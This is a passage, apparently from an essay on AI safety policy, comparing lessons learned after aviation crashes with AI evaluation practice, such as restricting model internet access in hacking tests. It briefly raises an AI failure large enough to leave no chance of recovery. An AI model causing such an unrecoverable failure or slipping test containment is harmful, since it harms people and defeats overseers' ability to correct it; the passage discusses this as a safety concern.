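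Institutions do learn from failures. After the MAX crashes, Congress rewrote the law on delegation within two years. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests, and Anthropic widened its search after missing an incident. But aviation's lessons came from crashes, and they don't always last. The FAA accepted a single sensor for MCAS decades after the DC-10 crash. Barkett and colleagues add that a large enough AI failure might leave no chance to recover, or be too hard to reconstruct for anyone to learn from it.
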